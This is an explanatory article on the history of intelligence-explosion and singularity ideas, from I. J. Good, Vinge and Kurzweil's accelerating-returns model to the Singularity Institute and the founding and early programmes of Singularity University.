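# Singularity University and the spread of intelligence-explosion ideas among technology investors and executives

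## The idea of an intelligence explosion and who promoted it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines improve their own intelligence, each improvement making the next faster or larger. Its proponents describe a mechanism called recursive self-improvement, in which artificial intelligence (AI) does the research that produces better AI, which then takes over the research. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known statement of the idea in 1965. For decades it interested mainly science-fiction writers and a few mathematicians and computer scientists. Between about 2000 and 2019, a handful of organisations, online forums and wealthy backers spread it from mailing lists to the leaders of technology companies.

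Singularity University and the Singularity Institute promoted different ideas. Singularity University, an unaccredited school founded in 2008 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and others, taught executives that technology in general changes at an accelerating pace. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, argued that self-improving AI would be powerful and dangerous. Both took their names from the "singularity", a predicted break in history caused by technology. People have used that word for at least three different claims, and much of the confusion about who believed what comes from conflating them.

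### Three meanings of "singularity"

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He believed it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

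People often leave out that proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoting the passage many years later, stopped just before it. Good was not pessimistic, though, and his paper opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already sketched a sequence of steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed the date would be 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, so that machines would be only "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, though he thought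 this less likely than not. The worry about control is older still. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip people and at some stage to take control.

The word "singularity" came into use to describe a limit to prediction rather than an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". For example, a novelist who wanted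 to set a realistic but still intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

Vinge returned to the subject at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He adopted Good's idea of a runaway process but thought Good had not faced its consequences, since such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect laws to stop it, because he thought every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody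 else gets there first. He also described how the process might fail. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, and no computer or network would ever awake.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that the history of technology shows "accelerating returns", meaning that information technology grows exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his reasoning as a succession of technologies, each of which levels off and is replaced by one that grows more steeply. Kurzweil started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He extrapolated these trends to place the Singularity, which he described as the merging of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

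On the Singularity Institute's blog, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: "accelerating change" (Kurzweil), the "event horizon" (Vinge) and the "intelligence explosion" (Good and Yudkowsky himself). The claims support one another in mild form but conflict in strong form. Change does feed on itself, minds smarter than ours would make the future strange, and such minds could probably improve their own design. But extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts Good's reasoning, because machines designed by other machines would not improve at the old rate.

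Yudkowsky's categories describe arguments, however, and people do not always fit just one. In 1993, Vinge took his predicted dates from the steady trend in computer hardware, his mechanism from Good, and only the conclusion about unpredictability from his own earlier work.

### How an explosion differs from steady doubling

A numerical example helps show how Kurzweil's curves differ from Good's feedback loop. If a technology's capability doubles every two years, it reaches 32 times its starting level after 10 years, about 1,000 times after 20 and about a million times after 40. These gains are enormous, but the figure is finite at every date, and no year differs in kind from the year before.

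If the first doubling instead takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time stays under 24 months, however many doublings take place. After *n* doublings, 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months have passed. The tenth doubling ends about 17 hours before the two years are up, and the twentieth about one minute before.

| Months elapsed | Capability, doubling every 24 months | Capability, doublings taking 12, 6, 3 … months |
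|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 24 | 2 | no finite value |

A mathematician would call the end point of the right-hand column a singularity, and the technological sense of the word borrows from this one.

Whether the intervals shrink depends on how much more research each doubling of capability requires than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling halves the time the machines need for any given piece of research. If every doubling requires the same amount of research, the intervals run 12, 6, 3 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. If each requires half as much again as the last, the intervals run 12, 9, 6.75 months, and infinitely many fit into 48 months. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes 12 months, and growth is exponential rather than explosive. If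 each requires three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 18 and then 27 months, and progress slows. An explosion of this kind therefore requires that the research needed for each doubling grow more slowly than the machines' research speed, and whether AI research meets that condition remains in dispute.

Yudkowsky brought the halving series into the singularity debate in 1996, when he was seventeen. He argued that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AIs do the work and run ever faster, each doubling takes half as long as the last. He told a mailing list that computer power would reach infinity four years after the computers doing the research attained human equivalence (two years, plus one, plus a half, and so on). In a two-line reply, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that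 it doubles every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998) largely agreed about the scenario, explaining that it illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible course of events, since nothing justified a doubling that went on forever. His confidence rested instead on his belief that, with computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI beyond human scientific ability within five years.

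Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the two ideas that Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of mixing. In a "speed explosion" the same kind of mind runs ever faster, while in an intelligence explosion the minds get better. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers identified one premise as crucial to the intelligence explosion. This premise, which he named the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how it might fail. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

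An intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite, which Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter both accept is physically impossible. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level, which could stop at some physical limit and still transform the world. One stage on the way is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. A later stage is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field; Chalmers suggests a gap like that between the cleverest human and a mouse. More recent writers also ask which parts of the loop AI has to take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions that better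 software alone could drive, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need AI to speed up chip production as well.

### The organisations

The Extropians, the oldest of the groups, were an early organised branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits. The philosopher Max More launched their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. He and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and conferences followed from 1992, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Their most lasting contribution was probably an e-mail list that began in 1991. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about recursive doubling on this list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity there with Vinge over two weeks in September 1998. The institute announced its closure in a letter to members, *Support our future* (2006).

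Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build self-improving AI. The institute later gave priority to making such AI safe, which turned Good's proviso about docility into a research programme. The work aimed at "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for superintelligent AI designed to have goals good for humanity.

The institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Hutter put attendance at close to a thousand by the end of that period. The Summit also brought outsiders to the subject, including Chalmers, who says an invitation to the 2009 meeting in New York spurred him to work on it.

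Between conferences, the discussion continued on two blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006. In 2009, Yudkowsky moved his essays on reasoning and AI to a new community site, LessWrong. The readers and writers of the two sites became known as the rationalist community.

Singularity University was founded in 2008 for a different audience. Its central term, "exponential technology", means any field that improves by regular doubling, such as computing or genome sequencing. The vocabulary comes from Kurzweil, and a student could accept all of it without having an opinion on whether AI will redesign itself.

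People often confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University, all the more because both have used the name "Singularity Summit" for their events. The institute ran the Summits up to 2012, and later ones were the school's. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Singularity University had acquired the conference. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to stop using the word "singularity". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and MIRI (2013) gave the avoidance of "brand confusion" with the school as the reason. A neutral name also appealed to the institute because researchers had said they might feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded narrow or partisan.

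### Where the positions part

Kurzweil argued that accelerating returns make the arrival of human-level AI predictable, and he welcomed it. Singularity University applied the same trends to business, arguing that companies that plan for steady change will lose to those that plan for exponential change. Yudkowsky's circle expected an intelligence explosion but stopped using hardware trends to predict its date. They thought it would end badly unless someone first solved the problem of Friendly AI. Critics in the technology industry rejected individual claims on technical and commercial grounds, while some scholars described the whole movement as a faith, an ideology or hype.

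Commentators disagree on three questions. The first is whether the promoters changed what AI companies did, or only gave them a way to describe decisions that cheaper computing and commercial rivalry would have produced anyway. The second is what investors and executives believed, since a person can pay for a course on exponential technology or donate to the Singularity Institute without expecting an intelligence explosion. The third is how the forecasts have turned out. The three meanings of "singularity" need separate tests, because hardware improving at the same pace would support Kurzweil's extrapolation but would not be evidence that Good's feedback loop has begun.

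## Kurzweil's case for accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil built and sold pattern-recognition software, and he began forecasting in order to time his products. He told the online forum Edge that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their inventions, even when the inventions work. So he tracked how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, and designed for the equipment he expected people to own by the time he finished. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) turned this planning method into a claim about the whole history of technology. He expanded the essay into a book four years later.

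Kurzweil argues that the computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially for a century, through several kinds of hardware, because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next one faster. He expects the growth to continue for the same reason. In his view, a brain is a physical system that processes information, and a machine with enough computing power and the right software could do whatever a brain does. He predicts that the hardware will be cheap by the 2020s and that researchers will get the software by studying the brain, so computers will match people by 2029. He also predicts that by 2045 the machines built in a single year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

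### A century of cheaper computing

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought, after adjusting for inflation. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

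Moore's law covers only the last part of this curve. Before integrated circuits, engineers used electromechanical calculators, then relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil argues that each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears a physical limit. By then a successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, but transistors were already selling in portable radios. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

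This is the best-supported part of the case. It concerns something measurable, has a long record, and addresses the objection that no exponential lasts forever, usually illustrated by rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, accepts that computing has a limit too, but puts it very far off. He calculates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, about 10¹⁶ times the capacity he assigns to all human brains. He also explains why the total might be predictable when its parts are not, just as the laws of thermodynamics describe a gas very well although nobody can predict the path of one molecule in it. The expectation that a new kind of hardware will always arrive in time is less well supported, since it rests on four past changes of hardware.

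### Tools that build better tools

Kurzweil needed a cause for the trend to justify expecting it to continue, and the cause he gave was feedback. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers had workstations that worked out many details of the next generation.

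Kurzweil considers technology a continuation of biological evolution, which he says also sped up. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the gap to the next milestone on the other. The milestones fall roughly on a straight line. To address the suspicion that he picked events to fit, he plots fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets a similar line. These lists only partly address the suspicion, because their compilers are all modern and probably favored events closer to their own time.

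Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That total is correct if one counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate climbs smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. A bigger problem is that "progress" has no unit, so nobody can check the doubling as they can check the price of computing.

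### The model

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. *V* is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *aW*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed: d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, which makes its growth exponential, and speed rises with it. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply speed.

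In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, this is the case where each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the last, so the doubling time stays constant.

But on Kurzweil's chart the doubling time shrank from three years to one. To account for this, he adds a third quantity, *N*, the amount people spend on computing. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, and he assumes this spending also grows exponentially. The second assumption becomes d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*.

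Suppose that, at the initial level of spending, speed grows by 10 per cent a year, which doubles it about every seven years. If spending then doubles at the start of each new decade, the growth rate doubles with it, to 20 per cent a year in the second decade and 40 per cent in the third. The doubling time falls to under four years and then to about two.

| Years elapsed | Speed, constant spending | Speed, spending doubling each decade |
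|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 30 | 17 | 465 |

If spending instead rises smoothly at a rate *g*, and *k* is the initial growth rate of knowledge, the solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil made a slip in the solution he printed in 2001, which simplifies to an exponential of *t*², in which the growth rate rises only linearly. His conclusion still follows from his assumptions.

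Even a double exponential is finite at every date. In an appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil considers a stronger feedback, d*W*/d*t* = *W*², under which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite time. This equation produces the halving series that Yudkowsky posted in 1996. Kurzweil rejects the equation, arguing that matter and energy are finite and that the historical data fit the slower double exponential. He defines the Singularity as the period when growth becomes so steep that it looks vertical to people living through it.

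In the model, the pace of discovery depends only on computing speed and spending. It leaves out human researchers, although people did most of the design work in the period the chart covers, and it doesn't account for the possibility that ideas become harder to find. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so the good fit is better evidence that computing improved at an increasing rate than of why it did.

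### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil accepts that a computer that runs a million times faster is only a faster calculator unless it has the right program. He calls hardware on the scale of the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His argument that cheap computing will lead to human-level AI depends on the premise that researchers will learn the software of intelligence from the brain, and that this work is speeding up as well.

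Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying about 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and about 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005, he lowered the figure to 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

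For the software, Kurzweil's evidence includes the exponential improvement of brain scanners, whose resolution he says doubles every year. He expected that by about 2030 "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He also says researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He often cites Lloyd Watts, whose computer model of part of the auditory system could locate and identify sounds.

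The third argument concerns complexity. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, most of it redundant, and compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. That is smaller than Microsoft Word, and only about half of it describes the brain. The finished brain contains vastly more information, which it acquires by growing and learning. For instance, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the developing brain repeats the pattern billions of times. Kurzweil concludes that the underlying design is within reach of human engineers.

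The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's initial design can be, but a short program can still be extremely hard to work out, especially from its output. Similarly, a sharper scan of a circuit need not reveal what it computes. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen later criticized the argument on this point, saying that further progress in understanding the brain gets harder as researchers learn more.

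Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. Between 2005 and 2029, that would make developers 16 times as productive and processors about 17 million times as cost-effective. He pointed out that algorithms had also improved. In one case, the number of operations needed to solve a standard class of equations fell by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. Even with such gains, his 2029 forecast relies much more on neuroscience than on the famous chart.

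Kurzweil called brain scanning the most compelling route, but in 2001 he also wrote that engineers could train large neural networks to understand language. He wrote that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This is closer than brain scanning to how companies later built large language models.

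### How he reached 2029 and 2045

For the hardware, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century machines. In his formula, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y* is 10 to the power of 6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
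| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The curve reaches the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. Kurzweil says that errors in his estimate of that capacity hardly matter, and he is right if the curve continues. If a brain needs 1,000 times as much computing as he thought, the date moves only to about 2031.

He then allowed time for the software. He expected good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by the end of the decade, a computer that could pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He based the year 2029 on both the hardware curve and his judgement of how fast brain research would go.

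Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on a calculation. By the book's figures, the computers built each year would have roughly the capacity of all living human brains by the early 2030s. He places the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, because that capacity would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for ten billion human brains. Spending $1 trillion a year on computing would then buy a billion times that capacity.

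The appendix to the same book and the formula both give a date of about 2049 for 10²⁶ calculations per second. For 2045, the formula yields only about a fortieth of that number. The four-year difference matters little to the argument, but it shows that 2045 is a rounded judgement of when the change becomes large enough to be called the Singularity.

Good's feedback loop also appears in the book. Once machines can do engineering, Kurzweil writes, they will redesign their own programs in an ever faster cycle. In his account, this cycle keeps the trend going after human designers can no longer keep up, whereas Yudkowsky thought that machines designing machines would break the trend. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind by a separate species of AI. He describes the resulting civilisation as still human, though mostly nonbiological.

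### Why the argument suited business audiences

Kurzweil's central lesson for planners is that people expect the future to change at the pace of the recent past, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so even experts extend it as a straight line. He illustrates the mistake with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of the lake when the owner goes on holiday and all of it seven doublings later.

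Kurzweil's historical examples were relevant to technology companies. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The project ended slightly early. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers over two years in the 1980s, and few people noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also over two years. An executive could conclude that a product with negligible sales might be a few doublings away from a mass market.

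He adds that people tend to overestimate what technology can do in the short term and underestimate what it can do in the long term. This is often a useful caution, but it also makes a forecast hard to fault early on, because an exponential trend and a failed one can look alike at first.

Kurzweil addresses investors directly in the essay. He opens by promising readers $40 trillion and explains the figure near the end. He argues that share prices reflect expectations of linear growth, so they should triple if everybody adopted the exponential view. The world's stock markets were then worth about $20 trillion, so tripling would add $40 trillion for "you", meaning everyone. In his 2005 book, he raised the offer to $80 trillion. The offer was a joke with a serious point, and he predicted that the gradual spread of his views would lift the market for several years.

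He also gave executives a reason to think that competition would drive progress towards intelligent machines whatever anyone decided. He argued that each step is just the next version of some company's product, and that a company that stopped improving its products would go out of business. At his own speech-recognition firm, a slightly more intelligent version always increased sales, while the previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price.

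Kurzweil wrote that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to predict which company or product will succeed, which is what matters most to an investor. A manager might use the law of accelerating returns to predict that genome sequencing will become cheap, but not to predict who will make money from it.

### Books, lectures and endorsements

Kurzweil's second book on AI, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, brought his forecasts to a wide public. A 2001 press profile, *Kurzweil's law*, calls it a best-seller that revived the debate about machine intelligence. The 2001 essay circulated online as a preview of his next book. That February, J. R. Molloy posted it to the Extropians' e-mail list after another member admitted that the $40 trillion figure had drawn him in. Kurzweil also published hundreds of articles, by himself and others, on his website, KurzweilAI.net, which he said attracted more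 than a million readers in six months.

*The Singularity Is Near* came with praise from well-known technologists. Bill Gates called Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence", and publicists were still using the line two decades later. The inventor Dean Kamen recommended the book to anyone who wondered about coming disruptions. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* that some of these technologies were too dangerous to develop. He used his comment to invite debate, writing that his views differed from Kurzweil's on the balance of promise and peril. None of the three men endorsed the 2045 date in his comment. Kurzweil (2020) reports in *Celebrating*, an anniversary page on his website, that the book sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages.

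In lectures, Kurzweil often contrasted his curves with other people's expectations. At a 2003 *Time* magazine conference, speakers had to describe the next fifty years. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted drugs that would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that the drugs would arrive in five to ten years.

Film and magazines then brought the argument to people who were unlikely to read a 600-page book. Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) followed Kurzweil on his speaking tours. Lev Grossman's February 2011 cover story for *Time* presented the forecast under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

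### What he kept and changed

Kurzweil, by then working at Google, published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024. He kept both dates and argued that the approach of the first showed he had been right. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that computers would pass the Turing test and reach AGI by 2029. Honigmann, reviewing the sequel for *The Spectator*, was least interested in the parts where Kurzweil celebrates his earlier predictions.

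Reviewers differ slightly on when Kurzweil expects the Singularity. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he now expects it in the 2040s, while Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives his date as around 2045. The first appears to be a looser wording of the same forecast.

The sequel gives more attention to the merger of people and machines. Kurzweil describes brain–computer interfaces that connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to extra layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He expects this to expand human intelligence "millions-fold". He also forecasts that by about 2030 medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He spends about 20 pages on dangers such as engineered viruses and AI with the wrong goals but, according to Nautilus, regards them as unlikely.

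A review on LessWrong, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil* (2024), notes that Kurzweil's new book is much less technical and has far fewer graphs than the old one, probably because readers now need less persuading that computers are improving. The National CIO Review's notice for chief information officers, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, opens with Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, calling the book essential reading.

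Accounts from 2025 give the same timetable. A Cato Institute review describes the Singularity as a merger due around 2045, after which people would have millions of times the computing power of an unaided brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical essay, quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In 2005, Kurzweil had used the billion figure to compare the capacity of one year's new computers with that of all human brains.

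## Singularity University and its executive students

Peter Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near* while trekking in Chile, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012). Diamandis had degrees in medicine and aerospace engineering and ran the X Prize Foundation, which offers cash prizes for inventions such as a reusable private spacecraft. In 1987, he had helped found the International Space University, which runs a summer course on all aspects of space. He decided there should be a similar school for the technologies Kurzweil described in the book.

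Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California. It taught graduate students in the summer and executives at other times of the year. Teachers used Kurzweil's charts of accelerating returns throughout the courses, but people who described the courses wrote much more about startups, 3D printing and biotechnology than about self-improving AI.

### The founding

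Diamandis shared the book with Bob Richards, a co-founder of the space university. Richards said in Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* that Diamandis changed his diet, began taking supplements and "drank the Kool-Aid". The two men considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space university's course, then decided the subject was large enough for its own university. Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University* dates the proposal to April 2007, but according to Popular Science, Diamandis approached Kurzweil late that year. Singularity University describes a pitch over dinner.

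On 20 September 2008, a few dozen people met in a conference room at Ames, about a mile from Google's headquarters. The technology writer Nicholas Carr listed many of them on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Kurzweil, Google's co-founder Larry Page, the Ames director Pete Worden, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. The audience included Philip Rosedale of the virtual world Second Life, Barney Pell of the search company Powerset and Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*. The organisers asked everyone to keep quiet until the public announcement. Dharmendra Modha of IBM posted a short account the next day, praising the "brilliant and sincere people" he had met, but it soon disappeared from his website.

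Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009. Google, the first corporate sponsor, had given $250,000, according to The Irish Times' *Saviours of mankind?*, a reprinted *Financial Times* report. *Singularity University Executive Program* (Richards, 2009) also credits the venture-capital firm ePlanet Ventures, the design-software company Autodesk and twelve individual "associate founders". Diamandis named all twelve in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), including Pell and Georges Harik, an early Google engineer. Nokia became a sponsor in 2010, and the biotechnology company Genentech signed an agreement with the school in 2012.

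NASA leased the school space in its research park. The press release from NASA (2009) listed Worden as a founder, but the agency later clarified that he had hosted the September conference and that he and his colleagues had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it. Chris DiBona, who handled Google's dealings with the school, told the *Financial Times* reporter that some of it felt "very science fiction" to him, though he did not think that was necessarily bad.

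Sponsors could evidently support the school without accepting Kurzweil's forecasts. Page was more enthusiastic, and the school's website quoted him as saying that if he were a student, this was where he would want to be. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet and was by then a Google executive, told the Mail & Guardian that Page's support had encouraged him to take part.

### The founders' case

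The founders started from Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth had spread from computing to medicine, energy and manufacturing. In the launch statement, carried in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), Kurzweil said only accelerating technologies had the scale to deal with problems such as poverty, disease and environmental damage. Diamandis liked to use hunger as an example. He told the *Financial Times* reporter that food is an arrangement of atoms, so tiny robots that could rearrange the atoms in algae or dirt could end hunger. His example works only if such robots are possible and cheap, and cheaper computing does not establish either.

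They also thought universities prepared people badly for rapid change. Diamandis complained that graduate students became experts on a single channel in a nerve cell and had nowhere to step back and think about large problems. Richards wanted to "bring in virtuosos and make them generalists". They did not propose to compete with MIT or Stanford, and the school offered no degrees, tests or papers.

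Diamandis promised chief executives "forward-looking radar", a sense of how the same technologies might change their companies over the next five to ten years. That is a much shorter horizon than Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045, and more useful for planning a budget.

Salim Ismail, who had run Yahoo's in-house incubator for new products, became the first executive director. He told Popular Science that he had not read any of Kurzweil's books. In *The New York Times explained* (2010), Ismail argued that even people who think Kurzweil's world-changing events are improbable should want somewhere to study them, because the effects would be so large. This is a fair argument for studying extreme possibilities, but it doesn't establish how much a company should spend on preparing for them. It applies equally to dangers, and Ismail said the curriculum gave significant time to risks.

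The founders knew that the name might put people off. Richards mentioned the danger of becoming "the Church of Ray". Diamandis said that he used "singularity" as a catch-all for exponentially growing technologies with powerful implications, and added, "I am not promoting or predicting what people might call 'the Singularity'." His usage is weaker than Kurzweil's, Vinge's or Good's because it does not imply that machines will become more intelligent than people.

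### The summer programme

About 1,200 people applied for the first summer programme, and 40 were admitted. The fee was $25,000 for nine weeks, including room and board, though about two dozen students received scholarships. The average age was 31, according to slides from Singularity University (2010). Seventeen of the students were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. The Popular Science reporter expected science-fiction enthusiasts but met practical people who mostly wanted to start businesses.

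The organisers divided the programme into thirds. During the first third, students heard lectures for up to ten hours a day on ten fields. One field covered AI, robotics and "cognitive computing", and the others included biotechnology, nanotechnology, energy, space, law and finance. Diamandis wrote that in one four-hour stretch students heard Cerf on the origins of the internet, Merkle on nanotechnology and the astronaut Dan Barry on risks in space exploration.

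In the second third of the course, students specialised. Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager, taught ten of them how to use forecasting models. She predicted a full simulation of a human brain by 2018, and the students calmly took notes. That morning they had flown over the Bay Area in a zeppelin, partly to see how a small aerospace company operates.

Students spent the last third of the program on team projects. Each team had to devise something that could affect a billion people within ten years, an exercise the school called "Ten to the Ninth Power". A project that starts with 1,000 users needs about 20 doublings to reach a billion, or one every six months for a decade. Every final presentation included a chart of exponential growth.

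The four teams of 2009 proposed:

- Gettaround, which would let people rent out their cars while they were not using them
- Acasa, which would build houses with a large 3D printer that extrudes concrete
- Xidar, a disaster-response system that runs on handheld devices
- One Global Voice, a platform for building applications on the basic mobile networks common in poorer countries.

None of the teams' projects needed advances in AI. The rules made this likely, because a team with a ten-year deadline had to start from existing technology. Sarah Sclarsic, a medical student on the Gettaround team, said the team chose transport rather than cancer or poverty because existing technology could improve it. Private cars sit idle up to 90 per cent of the time. In one weekend, the team built an iPhone application that located available cars, unlocked them and started them remotely.

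The presentations also served as pitches to the venture capitalists in the audience. Acasa asked for $10 million and 16 months to build a prototype house and get regulatory approval, and one listener called both figures "optimistic". Gettaround raised $250,000 from early investors and became Getaround, the school's best-known startup. In 2011, another group of students launched Matternet, which planned to deliver goods by drone in places without good roads.

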